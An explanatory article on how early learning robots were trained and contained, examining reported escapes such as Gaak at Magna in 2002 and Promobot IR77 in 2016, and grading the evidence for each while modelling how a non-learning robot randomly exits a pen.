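# Unintended exploration and containment failures in early learning robots

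## What a learning robot is, and what it means to contain one

A learning robot is one whose controller is developed through repeated trial and scoring rather than written by an engineer. The controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Researchers began developing controllers this way on physical robots in the early 1990s, often using small wheeled machines in walled pens. Since then, experimental robots have reportedly left their enclosures, damaged themselves, or earned their reward in ways nobody intended. The best known reports concern Gaak, in Rotherham in 2002, and Promobot IR77, in Perm in 2016. To judge such reports, a reader needs to know what a learning robot does from moment to moment, when its controller changes, and what keeps it in its pen.

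### One robot and its control cycle

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) let a controller develop entirely on a physical robot. The robot, a Khepera, was a disc 55 mm across that weighed 70 grams. It had two motor-driven wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, six at the front and two at the back. It ran in a closed-loop corridor 8 to 12 cm wide with polystyrene walls. The neural network that controlled it ran on a workstation in the researchers' office a few rooms away, connected to the robot by a cable.

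Every 300 milliseconds, the sensors measured how close the nearest surfaces were and sent eight readings down the cable to the network. The network had two output units, one for each wheel. Each unit multiplied every reading and every previous output by a weight (a stored number, positive or negative) and added up the results. The total set that wheel's speed and direction for the next 300 milliseconds. Because the total depended partly on the previous outputs, identical readings could produce different movements. A robot can therefore behave differently on two visits to the same spot without having learned anything in between.

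Alongside the cycle the workstation kept a score:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv the difference between their signed speeds, and i the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot with V = 0.5, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.2 scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Since the factors multiply, a robot that stands still, spins on the spot or presses against a wall scores close to zero.

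Every term in the formula comes from the robot's own wheels and sensors. Floreano and Mondada chose this so that the robot could evaluate its own performance in any surroundings. As a result, the formula contains nothing about where the robot is, and only the walls kept it in the corridor. On an open floor beyond the polystyrene, the sensors would have detected no obstacles and the robot would have had no bends to take, so a robot that drove straight ahead would probably have scored better outside the corridor than in it.

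### Two ways to make a controller

Floreano and Mondada used evolutionary robotics, which scores a population of controllers, breeds a new population from the best, and repeats. Their population was 80 lists of network weights, all random at the start. The workstation loaded one list at a time and let the robot run for 80 actions, which took 24 seconds. Between controllers, it drove the wheels at random speeds for 5 seconds so that no controller inherited a good or bad starting position from the one before. Eighty turns take a little under 39 minutes, the time they report for a generation. Lists with higher scores had a better chance of becoming parents. The program sometimes swapped sections between two parents, and it changed some of the weights slightly at random.

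Most of the early controllers turned in place, and the best ones crept forward at about 2 mm per second. By around the fiftieth generation the best drove full laps without touching anything. Their speed peaked at 48 mm per second, although the motors could reach 80. One explanation is that at full speed the robot would have covered 24 mm between sensor readings, in a corridor that left it only a few centimetres to spare. Consistent with this, Floreano and Keller (2010) report in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that collisions became frequent when experimenters artificially raised the speed.

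Each of these networks stayed fixed during its 24 seconds, and the workstation made all the changes between generations. If an evolved robot of this kind rolls out of its pen in the middle of a trial, its movement results from the weights it started with and the situation it encountered, not from anything it learned during the trial. Saying "it learned to escape" would mean that controllers in earlier generations that left the pen had scored well, and that the program had copied them for that reason.

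Reinforcement learning spreads the change differently. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of learning behaviour through trial-and-error interaction with a changing environment. At each step the learner receives some indication of its state, chooses an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been best. It has to find a policy, the field's word for a controller, that makes the long-run total of reward as large as possible. A common version of that total is

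r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The evolutionary program had one score per controller and no information about which movements had earned it. A reinforcement learner can use the reward from each step, and it can adjust the policy during a trial as well as between trials. Such a robot may leave its pen under a controller that differs from the one it had a minute earlier.

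The methods overlap. Kaelbling and colleagues count genetic algorithms, the kind of program that Floreano and Mondada used, as one of two main strategies for solving reinforcement-learning problems. Some evolved networks also change while the robot moves. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe a later Khepera experiment in which evolution set the rules by which each connection altered itself, so the connections kept changing for as long as the robot ran. In most of the work they survey, however, the scoring took place in simulation and the researchers loaded only the finished controllers onto a robot. One of these controllers used two light sensors to drive a Lego robot over a white surface with a black border. It worked on the real robot, but the paths differed significantly from the simulated ones. "The robot was learning" could therefore mean several things,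 and for any particular incident the first thing to establish is whether the controller was changing at the time.

### Reward and exploration

Reward, usually called fitness in evolutionary robotics, is the number a learner is trained to increase. It stands in for what the designer wants, and the two can differ. Floreano and Mondada wanted a robot that would get around as much as possible while avoiding obstacles, and they scored it on speed, straightness and distance from the nearest surface. In a ring-shaped corridor, this score matches their goal closely, because a robot that drives fast and straight while keeping away from the walls ends up doing laps. In a large empty room, a robot driving in one wide circle would also score well but would visit very little of the room.

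Exploration means trying actions or places whose results the learner doesn't know yet. Kaelbling and colleagues explain why a learner needs it using a row of gambling machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player who always chooses the machine that looks best so far may never find a better one, but a player who keeps sampling wastes turns on bad machines. Exploration is more worthwhile when the player has more turns left.

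*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) divides exploration techniques into undirected and directed, a distinction from the early 1990s. Undirected exploration picks some actions at random. Directed exploration uses what the learner has recorded to steer it towards less-visited states, for example through a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for reaching them. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can select unsafe actions repeatedly, and they single out robotics as a field where this matters. While a bad move in a board game only loses the game, a robot that picks "full speed ahead" next to a ledge goes over it. Unless something records the fall and feeds it back to the learner, the robot may do the same on the next trial. In the evolutionary method, exploration comes from the random weights and random changes, and the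 robot carries out whatever actions they produce.

### Theseus, a mouse that could get stuck

Exploration can also follow a fixed rule. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built an early example at Bell Laboratories around 1950, a maze-solving machine named Theseus that became famous in its later form as a wooden mouse. *Computers and Automata*, which Shannon published in 1953, describes the mouse. The maze was a five-by-five grid of squares with movable partitions. The mouse had no motor. It carried a magnet, and an electromagnet under the floor pulled it along. About 110 relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges, controlled the electromagnet. On its first run the mouse ran into partitions and blind alleys until it reached the goal. When it was put down again in any square it had already visited, it went straight to the goal.

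In the same article, Shannon roughly defined learning by saying that a machine learns if some chosen measure of its success tends to improve over time in a given class of environments. Theseus meets this definition, though it had only an electrical contact at the goal and no running score like the Khepera's.

Sugimoto (2010), in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, reconstructed how the memory worked from an unpublished typescript by Shannon and the record of a conference talk he gave, published in 1952. Both concern the first version of the machine, in which a metal finger moved through the maze instead of the mouse. For each square, two relays stored which of four directions the finger had taken when it last left that square. While exploring, the finger started from the stored direction, turned 90 degrees counter-clockwise and tried that side. If it met a wall, it went back to the centre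 of the square and turned another 90 degrees. It tried the side it had come in by only after the other three. Once it had found the goal, the machine followed the stored directions instead. These no longer included detours into dead ends, because the last exit from a square had overwritten the earlier ones.

This worked as long as the maze stayed the same. If somebody moved the partitions, the stored directions could send the finger around a loop that no longer led to the goal. Shannon added a counter, which he called the discouragement circuit. In a maze of 25 squares, a route that never repeats a square takes at most 24 moves. When the finger had passed through 23 squares without reaching the goal, the counter switched the machine back to exploring at the next square. The counter limited how long the machine could follow its stored directions, but did not detect the loop itself.

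Sugimoto believes that the mouse kept the main circuits of the finger machine, although she found no circuit diagram for the mouse among Shannon's papers or at MIT. Shannon described the finger machine, at least, as storing directions and using a fixed order of turns. MIT Technology Review's *Mighty Mouse* instead describes relays that record walls, and it quotes an AT&T executive who calls the search random.

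### Containment

Containment is everything meant to keep a robot's actions and their effects inside a chosen space, including walls, stops, software limits and supervision. The definition includes effects because a robot arm bolted to a table can still throw something across the room. A boundary failure occurs when a robot leaves its permitted space, whatever the cause.

Theseus was about as well contained as a moving machine can be, because the mouse could go only where the magnet under the floor took it. A 1952 film of the machine ends with Shannon walling the mouse into a single square. The Khepera drove itself, and its containment was the polystyrene, the box around the corridor, and its low weight, since a 70-gram robot does little harm to anything it hits. The low weight mattered a lot. Floreano and Mondada write that the robot ran for weeks and spent most of that time crashing into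 walls and obstacles, because a method that starts from random controllers guarantees collisions. Nobody supervised it, because the aim was to run the process without human intervention.

A trained habit of avoiding walls contains a robot less reliably than a physical wall does. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which predator robots evolved to chase prey robots. In one simulated run, the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before they would have hit a wall, so controllers that ignored walls scored about as well as those that avoided them, and the skill decayed. A pen that relies on the robot's own avoidance can therefore become less secure as the robot gets better at its task.

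### Four causes of a boundary failure

A headline that a robot has "escaped" fits at least four causes, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest containment failure is a gap in the barrier, such as a gate left open or a wall that is too low. Such a failure need not involve learning, since a clockwork car would leave through the same opening.

Exploration causes an exit when the robot reaches the edge because its learning process is trying something it has no result for yet. These exits should be scattered and most common early in training, when the controller is close to random. If the reward is badly specified, so that leaving the pen or something that tends to lead to it raises the score, exits should instead become more frequent as training goes on. A single exit isn't enough to tell the two causes apart, so explanations based on one event call for caution.

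Ordinary faults and handling errors are also often good explanations. A sensor fails, a battery runs down, or somebody loads the wrong controller or walks away from a robot that is still switched on. Floreano and Mondada remark that most robots available in 1994 tended to break down during the long continuous runs that evolution requires.

One event can have several of these causes at once. Suppose that weeks of collisions by half-random controllers loosen a panel of the Khepera's corridor, and that a researcher notices but forgets to fix it. A later controller pushes through the gap onto the open floor. The sensor readings drop there, the score rises, and the program copies that controller's weights into the next generation. Exploration loosened the panel, a handling error left it loose, the gap let the robot out, and the formula rewarded the exit. Refitting the panel would have kept the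 robot in. Correcting the formula would not have prevented the first exit, but it would have stopped the program from favouring controllers that repeated it.

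## The reported escapes and how good the evidence is

Tracing an escape to one of these causes requires knowing the state of the barrier, whether the controller was changing at the time, and what people had been doing just before. Most of this information is unpublished for the best-known escapes. The record consists of news stories, blog posts and company statements, and several of the people quoted in them stood to gain from a good story. The evidence that a robot left the place where it should have stayed ranges from fairly good to almost worthless, depending on the case. There is hardly any evidence that something the robot had learned helped it to leave.

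### The Living Robots project

Gaak belonged to Living Robots, an evolutionary-robotics experiment that was also a visitor attraction at Magna, a science centre in Rotherham, South Yorkshire. Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield University professor and a judge on the television show *Robot Wars*, led the project. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* put the cost at £500,000 and the planned length at two years, after 18 months of preparation. Magna set up a 500-seat auditorium and scheduled half-hour shows from 27 March 2002. Admission to the centre was £6.99 for adults and £4.99 for children, according to the NZ Herald.

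At the launch there were five large predator robots with metal fangs and six smaller prey robots. The prey had solar panels and recharged by parking under bright white lights in the arena. The predators had no solar power, so to recharge they had to catch a prey robot and drain its battery. Each robot used infra-red sensors to tell the two kinds apart.

A robot's fitness score was just the amount of energy it had, a simpler measure than the Khepera's. From time to time the researchers were to copy half of the "genes" of each of the two robots with the most energy into another robot, which would replace the weakest. The Independent described the genes as instructions for where, when and how fast to move. Simple neural networks controlled the robots, so the genes were presumably network weights, as in the Khepera experiment.

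Under this scheme a robot had nothing to gain by leaving, because the lights and the prey were all inside the arena and a robot outside it could only run its battery down. Controllers changed when the researchers copied genes from one robot to another. The launch coverage doesn't mention any controller that altered itself while its robot was driving.

It is unclear how far the robots had evolved by June. The show had been open for twelve weeks when Gaak got out, but the press coverage doesn't give the number of rounds of selection. Each round at Magna replaced just one robot in a population of eleven, whereas the Khepera had needed about fifty full generations. Given the 18 months of preparation, the robots may have started with controllers that already worked.

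### Gaak, 19 June 2002

The fullest account from the time is Higgens's *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (2002), a newspaper story published on 20 June. Gaak was out of the arena that day, for minor repairs according to another version of the story in the Australian newspaper The Age, which a blogger copied out under the title *Robot on the run*. Staff were keeping the robot in a small makeshift paddock. Sharkey said that he turned his back on it and returned 15 minutes later to find that it had forced its way out. It had gone down an access slope and through the front door of the centre. Dan Lowthorpe, a 27-year-old visitor from Sheffield, nearly drove over it at the main entrance to the car park. The date of 19 June comes from Higgens's statement that this happened "yesterday".

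Sharkey found the paddock empty and Lowthorpe met the robot outside, but nobody quoted in the coverage saw Gaak leave the paddock, go down the slope or pass through the door. The route is therefore a reconstruction, and "forced" is an inference from how the paddock looked afterwards. The coverage also leaves out what the paddock was made of, whether the front door was open, how far the robot travelled and how fast it could go. A visitor could have moved the robot part of the way, although there is no sign that anyone did.

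Neowin's *Robot makes a dash for its life* relayed a BBC version of the story, in which the motorist spoke to the broadcaster. His words closely resemble those Higgens printed. The BBC and Higgens may have interviewed him separately, but if they worked from the same statement, their agreement adds little evidence.

Gaak still probably left the building. Two named people, one of them a visitor rather than a member of staff, described it within about a day, and nothing in their account is physically implausible. Magna had a reason to publicise the event, since it was selling tickets to see these robots, and Lowthorpe told the press that he had come especially for them. Some readers were unimpressed from the start. In the Lemonodor blog's *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002), posted the day the story appeared, the writer answered the opening line about robots that think for themselves with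 "Uh huh." But nobody seems to have produced evidence that Magna staged anything.

The claim about learning is much weaker. It goes back to Sharkey's statement that the robots had all "learnt a significant amount" since March, and that Gaak's ability to navigate out of the building had surprised the team. He was describing three months of progress by the whole group, and the headline writer added the claim that Gaak had learned to escape.

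The headline could be right only if earlier escapes had scored well, which seems unlikely because all the energy in the experiment was in the arena. The paddock had no prey to catch, and nobody reported any process that could have changed the controller there, so Gaak most likely drove out with the same weights it had when somebody put it there.

Twelve weeks of selection for catching prey might have made Gaak faster or better at following walls, and either could have got it out sooner than a random controller. The team could have checked this by timing robots with early and late controllers in the same paddock, but there is no report of such a test. A 15-minute exit is not impressive in itself, because the time an aimless robot needs to find a way out depends on its speed, the size of the pen and the width of the gap, and nobody published any of these figures for Gaak.

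Sharkey's own account directly supports two other causes. A temporary pen gave way and no second barrier stopped the robot, and the staff had left a working robot switched on and unattended. Together these are enough to explain the exit. Exploration in the strict sense would require a learning process to have been running at the time.

Nobody appears to have published a post-mortem or technical paper on the escape. There also seems to be no log from the robot, and no later statement in which Sharkey explains what he found at the paddock. His remarks in the week of the escape are the nearest thing to an official account. He told the press there was no need to worry because the robots were "perfectly harmless", which may be partly why nobody investigated.

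### How the Gaak story grew

Writers began to change the details within a day. Slashdot's *"Living robot" Escapes Lab, Makes It To...Parking Lot* (2002), also from 20 June, called the makeshift paddock a "cage". A robot that breaks out of a cage sounds stronger and more determined than one that pushes through a temporary fence.

*The First Thinking Machines*, an introductory book chapter on artificial intelligence, opens with a more dramatic version of the Gaak story. In this version, Gaak had been injured in battle and "sidled past hundreds of spectators" on its way to the exit ramp. The original story does mention hundreds of visitors, but they were watching the robots in the arena, which Gaak had already left. The battle injury may come from a misplaced phrase in The Age's version, which makes it look as though the robots "do daily battle for minor repairs."

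OxPol's *Escape of the Gaak*, a post about the ethics of war on an Oxford University politics blog, makes the largest addition to the story. In its version, the robot follows a barrier to a gap, goes through and crosses the car park to the M1 motorway. The M1 does pass close to Rotherham, but Higgens placed the near miss at the entrance to the car park, and the driver was a visitor on his way in. The post also changes how the robot got out, from pushing through a weak fence to following a barrier until it found a gap. This change makes the escape sound more skilful and strengthens the post's lesson about how unpredictable learning machines are, but the original report doesn't support it.

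The reports disagree even on the number of robots. The Independent counted eleven at the launch, while Higgens wrote in June that Gaak was one of twelve. Before the opening, a Slashdot contributor called Daath had listed 15 predators and 6 prey in *Learning Autonomic Robots*, but the 15 is probably a slip for 5. The twelfth robot could be a spare, a later addition or a miscount. The discrepancy has no bearing on the escape, but it shows how little checking went into the coverage, because anyone at Magna could have settled it.

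### Promobot IR77

In June 2016 the Russian company Promobot announced that one of its robots, IR77, had got out of a test site in Perm and stopped in the road. The company makes robots that greet and inform people in public places. They recognise speech, answer with recorded messages and show information on a large chest screen. IR77 was a prototype for the third version.

The company's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, told a Russian news agency that the robot got out because an engineer had driven onto the testing ground and forgotten to close the gates, according to RT's *Robot escapes testing grounds, disturbs traffic in Russia*. The team took 45 minutes to notice that the robot was missing, and by the time they found it, a crowd had gathered and the police had arrived. Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* reported that IR77 had travelled about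 50 metres to the street before it lost power, and that it had blocked a lane of traffic for about 40 minutes. In its blog post, the company called the episode a successful test of the robot's new navigation system because the robot had hurt nobody and was undamaged.

Accounts of the day differ in small ways. Atlas Obscura's *Is the Internet's Favorite Robot a Fraud?* (2016) dated the escape to 14 June, a Tuesday. *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt*, by Chris Mills, news editor of the technology site BGR, placed it around midday on the Wednesday. In Mills's summary of the company's story, the robot left through the offices after the testing. Kivokurtsev said it left the testing ground through the gates. Most of this coverage relied on translation, so these differences don't prove that the story was invented, but they leave it unclear which exit the robot used.

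It is also doubtful that IR77 was a learning robot. RT quoted Kivokurtsev as saying it was "learning automatic movement algorithms", but the company's blog, as summarised by Live Science, described engineers testing a new positioning system for avoiding collisions. Such a test doesn't require a robot to learn, and none of the reports describes a reward, a score or a controller that changed during the test.

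About a week later, Live Science reported another escape attempt, citing the British tabloid The Mirror. According to the report, engineers had reprogrammed IR77 after the first incident, and it had then tried to leave again. Kivokurtsev told The Mirror that the company might have to dismantle it. A real second exit would suggest either that the reprogramming had missed the cause or that somebody had again left the way open, but the reports don't name a gate, a route or a witness. The next day, a reporter at Atlas Obscura received an email about the dozens of letters the company said it was getting from around the world, asking it to spare the robot.

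### The case for a stunt, and the company's replies

Mills thought the company had made the whole thing up for publicity, but said he had no proof. Aleksei Iuzhakov, whom Atlas Obscura describes as Promobot's founder, later discussed a number of the allegations with the site's reporter and answered some better than others.

The objection that got the most attention was that photographs and videos show the robot's face and screen lit up, although the company said it had stopped because its battery died. Iuzhakov replied that separate batteries power the display and the motors. That is a sensible design and would fully explain the pictures. Anyone with access to a Promobot could have confirmed it, but the coverage doesn't mention that anybody did, so the lit screen is weak evidence either way.

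The kerbs are harder to explain. In the videos and in Google Street View images of the alley, Mills saw kerbs of an inch or two (about 2.5 to 5 centimetres), whereas earlier videos of the robot showed it only on very smooth ground. Iuzhakov answered that a Promobot can get over kerbs of up to four centimetres. By his figure, the robot could have crossed the lower kerbs in that range but not the higher ones. Nobody published the heights of the kerbs along the actual route, so it is unclear whether the robot could have crossed them.

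Mills also found it odd that no one had noticed a machine rolling past at about one mile an hour. This is one of his weaker points, because at that speed a robot covers 50 metres in just under two minutes, and a quiet alley can easily go unwatched for that long. He made a stronger point when he asked whether there was really no stair or closed doorway between the pen and the street, and Iuzhakov's published answers don't address it. Mills also expected the traffic police to lift the robot the short distance to the kerb rather than close the lane, though he admitted that he had very little experience of Russian police.

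The photographs on the company's blog had no metadata, the embedded record of when a picture was taken and with what camera. Iuzhakov said the data was lost during uploading, which happens fairly often. But as Mills had already pointed out, photographs in the blog's earlier posts still had their metadata, so the explanation works only if this set was uploaded differently. The original files would have settled the matter, but there is no report that the company offered them to anyone.

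Mills traced the English-language coverage back to the company's blog and to Central European News, an agency that other journalists had accused of publishing false stories. He could find no video from a bystander, only the one on the company's account. RT had used a different agency, but the speaker was again the company's co-founder. The lack of independent footage is striking for an event that supposedly blocked a city street for 40 minutes in front of a crowd. This objection also has the least satisfactory answer, because Atlas Obscura records only a general denial from Iuzhakov that the company staged incidents.

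The timing suited the company. A week before the escape, it had announced plans to present the third version at either the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco that September or an event in Moscow, and its post about the escape ended by repeating them. Iuzhakov said the publicity had left the company "stunned and shocked". Magna had a motive too, so a motive alone proves little. Mills was also suspicious that a polished blog post had appeared within hours, but Live Science reported that the company posted it the next day, which would have left plenty of time to write it.

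The company's later publicity damages its credibility more than the lit screen does. In July it sent journalists a story about a Promobot that had learned to play *Pokémon Go*, with a video in which the robot doesn't seem to catch anything. In August it released a video in which a robot interrupts three people watching the Olympic opening ceremony and lectures them in biblical language about arrogance and wealth. Iuzhakov said the team had loaded IR77 with works by Kant, Hegel and other philosophers, along with the Old and New Testaments, and that the robot had put the speech together itself. Mills told Atlas Obscura that this seemed too good to be true for a company that had never before claimed deep expertise in machine learning. The June escape could still have been a real accident, but the company's word alone isn't enough to establish that.

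A Promobot almost certainly stood in a road in Perm, since there are pictures of it from several angles. Whether it drove there by accident is unknown, and only the company that was selling it claims to know. Later writers have dropped this doubt. On Robohub, Perlongo (2016), in *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam*, shared a BBC item that still included the word "reportedly", but Pocketmags' *When AI Goes Wrong* calls IR77 "a persistent escape artist" without qualification. Even if the company's story is entirely true, the robot only drove itself through a gate that an engineer had left open.

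### Three lesser cases

The oldest of the remaining reports, *Roaming robots* (Times Higher Education, 29 May 1998), is a short, joking item about three Khepera robots that the University of Sussex's Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics had mislaid. It includes a comparison to the Loch Ness monster, a suggestion that the robots may be worrying sheep, and a request that anyone who spots one in the shrubbery tell Matt Quinn at Sussex. It cites an electronic discussion group as its source. Nothing in it suggests that anyone had left the robots running. A Khepera fits in a pocket, so most likely somebody borrowed or misplaced them.

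Magna lost another of Sharkey's machines in July 2003, and this time the cause is clear. The Flyborg was a robotic airship about four metres long that his team had designed for indoor shows. A forum user copied a news report of the loss, including a statement from Magna's spokesman, into *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway*. Two technicians were moving the airship into the main building. They had kept it tethered to themselves but had to untether it to get it through the entrance doors, so they held on to the gondola, the compartment that hangs below the envelope. A strong gust then tore the airship off the gondola and carried it upwards. Staff warned Manchester and Sheffield airports and offered a reward.

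The Flyborg's loss became an AI story because the airship had a computerised "brain" for avoiding obstacles. On 16 July, seb (2003), in *Flyborg*, told an internet mailing list that a balloon "controlled by an onboard AI" had escaped and could fly independently for up to a week. According to the news report, it might float for a week before it deflated. seb also mentioned a reward of "15 grand", but £15,000 was Magna's valuation of the airship. An airship normally carries its motors and electronics in the gondola, so what drifted away over Yorkshire was probably a bag of gas with no controller attached. It escaped after the technicians had removed one restraint and were holding it by hand instead.

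The most recent case is from Shanghai. On 2 November 2026 the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT put six of its G2 humanoid robots to work in a convenience store for 24 hours and streamed it live. The most direct report is *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功"转正"* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. It relays the company's own assessment, written as a mock staff appraisal at the end of a trial period. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, 683 of them greeting customers. Four of the six passed. The cleaning robot was one of the two that failed. Late at night it came to a full rubbish bin, left its set route and went out of the shop. AGIBOT said it would have to readjust the rules for that robot's post.

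This report is somewhat credible because AGIBOT was admitting a failure, and because more than two million people had watched the stream, so an invented exit would have been easy to expose. But a runaway cleaning robot is also entertaining, so AGIBOT could benefit from the story. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), a Hungarian article, described the event as mainly an advertisement, not a serious experiment. A Russian article, *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине*, noted that AGIBOT had not disclosed how often human operators stepped in. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of any robot's movement was autonomous.

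Of these cases, the Shanghai one includes the most explicit claim that the robots improve while they work. AGIBOT had released a new control model, GO-3 Preview, four days earlier. IT之家 repeats the claim that a G2 running it in a real convenience store finds the causes of its own failures and adjusts its strategy without human demonstrations. Even if that is accurate, it wouldn't show that the cleaning robot's controller changed that night, or that any change made it leave. The robot may simply have met a situation its software couldn't handle well. AGIBOT doesn't explain in its summary why a full bin, a fairly ordinary event on a cleaning round, would lead the robot to go into the street.

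Retellings changed this story too, and faster than in 2002. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) stayed close to the Chinese report but added that the robot failed to return to its position. Петрозаводск говорит, a Russian local news site, relayed another outlet's summary of a third outlet's report. In its version, the robot collided with the bin, lost its coordination and walked off the job, and the shop's management fired it.

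### Grading the evidence

The table grades the evidence that each robot left its permitted space without anyone intending it to. A high grade means the people responsible described a specific physical cause and took steps that would have been hard to fake. A medium grade means a named witness or a public broadcast supports the claim, but nobody investigated. A low grade means the account comes mainly from someone with a stake in it and serious doubts remain. A very low grade means there is no account of how the robot left. Learning has a separate column because a well-documented exit may have nothing to do with learning.

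| Case | Who reported it | Which barrier failed | Is learning shown to have contributed? | Confidence in an accidental exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaak, Rotherham, 2002 | Noel Sharkey and a motorist, through Higgens | A makeshift paddock, with nobody watching for 15 minutes | No. Sharkey said only that the robots had learnt a lot since March | Medium |
| Promobot IR77, Perm, 2016 | The company, through its blog and RT | A gate that an engineer reportedly left open | No. No report describes a reward or a changing controller | Low |
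| Promobot IR77, claimed second attempt, 2016 | The company, through The Mirror and Live Science | None named | No | Very low |
| Three Kheperas, Sussex, 1998 | An online discussion group, through Times Higher Education | None named | No | Very low |
| Flyborg, Rotherham, 2003 | Magna's spokesman, in *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway* | A tether that staff had removed, then their grip on the gondola | No. A gust of wind carried it off | High |
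| AGIBOT G2, Shanghai, 2026 | The manufacturer, through IT之家 | A set route in software; no physical barrier reported | No. AGIBOT claims that its robots improve in use, but does not link this to the exit | Medium |

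## How a robot can leave an enclosure without aiming to

There is no evidence in any of these cases that a robot learned to escape. A useful comparison is a robot that has learned nothing and drives straight until it hits something, then turns and drives on. If its pen has a gap, it will probably go through it sooner or later. A short calculation suggests that in a small pen this takes minutes rather than hours.

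### How long a bouncing robot takes

The pen has area A, and the robot moves at speed v. The gap's effective width w is its actual width minus the robot's width, because a robot that clips either edge bounces back into the pen. Suppose the robot has bounced around long enough to be equally likely to be anywhere in the pen and heading in any direction.

A robot heading squarely at the gap will leave within the next short time dt if it is less than v × dt away. It must then be inside a strip of floor with area w × v × dt, and the chance of that is w × v × dt / A. For a robot that approaches at an angle θ, the gap is effectively narrower, which multiplies the chance by cos θ. A robot heading away from the gap has no chance at all. The average of this factor over all headings, counting zero for the half that point away, is 1/π. The chance of leaving per second is therefore

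vw / (πA)

and the mean exit time is

T = πA / (vw)

The robot's chance of leaving per second stays the same however long it has been inside, so the probability that it is still there after a time t is e^(−t/T), where T is the average time it takes to leave.

Any figures for Gaak's paddock have to be assumed. If the pen covers 9 square metres, the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second (about a quarter of walking pace), and the gap is 0.3 metres wider than the robot, the mean exit time is about 314 seconds. The robot then has a 94% chance of getting out within the 15 minutes for which Sharkey left Gaak alone. If the gap is only 0.1 metres wider than the robot, the mean rises to about 942 seconds and the chance falls to 62%. A gap just 7 centimetres wider than the robot would still give it a roughly even chance. On these assumptions, a robot with no ability to find exits would probably have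 left the paddock within 15 minutes.

### How far to trust the formula

Mathematicians study the same problem as "open billiards", in which a point moves at constant speed, reflects off the walls as light does off a mirror, and disappears when it reaches a hole. Altmann, Portela and Tél (2012), in *Leaking Chaotic Systems*, derive the same escape rate from the theory of gases leaking from a container. They note that its three-dimensional version is the law W. C. Sabine found in 1898 for how quickly sound dies away in a room.

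Their derivation assumes that the hole is small enough for the remaining particles to stay evenly spread as others escape, and that the motion is chaotic enough to keep mixing positions and directions. They tested the small-hole assumption by simulating a heart-shaped table with 5% of its edge open. The formula predicted an escape rate of 0.027, in the simulation's units, and the measured rate was 0.030. In the assumed pen, a 0.3-metre gap takes up 2.5% of the 12-metre perimeter, so this kind of error is unlikely to change the conclusion.

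The assumption about mixing is more of a problem, because most pens are rectangular. *Recent advances in open billiards with some open problems* (Dettmann, 2010) lists the rectangle among the few shapes in which the motion is perfectly regular, and Dettmann expects a steady exponential escape rate only in fairly special cases. Whether a robot escapes a rectangle can depend on its heading. *Guaranteed Escape for a Bouncing Robot in Pipe Chains* (Bahoo, Kamaludeen and Kundu, 2026) describes this for a point robot that leaves each wall at the same angle at which it arrived. If the slope of its path, scaled by the sides of the rectangle, is irrational, its bounces eventually come arbitrarily close to every point on the wall, so it reaches any opening. If the scaled slope is rational, the robot repeats a finite set of bounce points and may never reach the exit. For example, a robot that starts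 from the middle of one wall of a square pen at 45 degrees keeps tracing the same diamond and never reaches a gap near a corner.

A real robot rarely repeats a path that exactly. Its wheels slip and it leaves each wall at a slightly different angle, which makes its motion more like the mixing that the formula needs. Where some regularity survives, escape may slow over time. *An investigation of escape and scaling properties of a billiard system* (2024) found in simulations that holes over the regular regions of the motion produced exponential escape at first and a slower decline later. The formula is therefore more reliable for typical exits than for the rare cases where a robot is still inside after an hour.

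Physical evidence also comes from experiments with Weasel Balls, four-dollar toys that contain a battery and a motor but no sensors or computer. In *Stochastic Modeling, Control, and Verification of Wild Bodies*, Gierl, Bobadilla and colleagues let groups of these balls loose in areas walled with low bricks and connected by gates. They argued that the rate at which a ball passes through a gate should be proportional to its speed and the gate's length, and inversely proportional to the area it is in, as in the formula above. In one experiment, two equally large gates connected a region to another of twice its area, and all the balls started in the smaller one. After 102 seconds, a third were in the smaller region and two thirds in the larger, as the model predicted. In another experiment, with twice as much gate length leading one way as the other, the balls again settled at one third and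 two thirds, in 224 seconds. These results support the formula's dependence on area and gap width, but they don't test the factor of π.

### A robot that "forced its way out"

The calculation assumes an open gap, whereas The Independent reported that Gaak had "forced its way out" of its paddock. A bouncing robot can also force its way out without aiming to, because it hits the fence so often. Altmann and colleagues give the mean time between collisions as π times the enclosed area, divided by the product of the robot's speed and the perimeter. For the assumed pen, this is just under 8 seconds. In 15 minutes the robot would hit the fence about 115 times, or nine or ten times per metre. A makeshift panel that shifts a little with each hit could open well before the 15 minutes are up.

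Weasel Balls regularly get through weak barriers without aiming to. In *Controlling Wild Bodies Using Linear Temporal Logic*, Bobadilla, Sanchez and colleagues built one-way gates from stacks of paper, which bend when a ball pushes from one side and block it from the other. In hundreds of trials, the balls always ended up striking the gates. Someone who saw only the bent paper and the empty region might well say that the ball had forced its way out.

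However, paper bends more easily than most fences. Whether Gaak could have opened its paddock by bumping into it depends on the robot's weight, its motors and how the panels stood, and nobody reported any of these. If the paddock could withstand a hundred collisions, chance would not be a good explanation, and it would make more sense to ask whether somebody had left a panel open.

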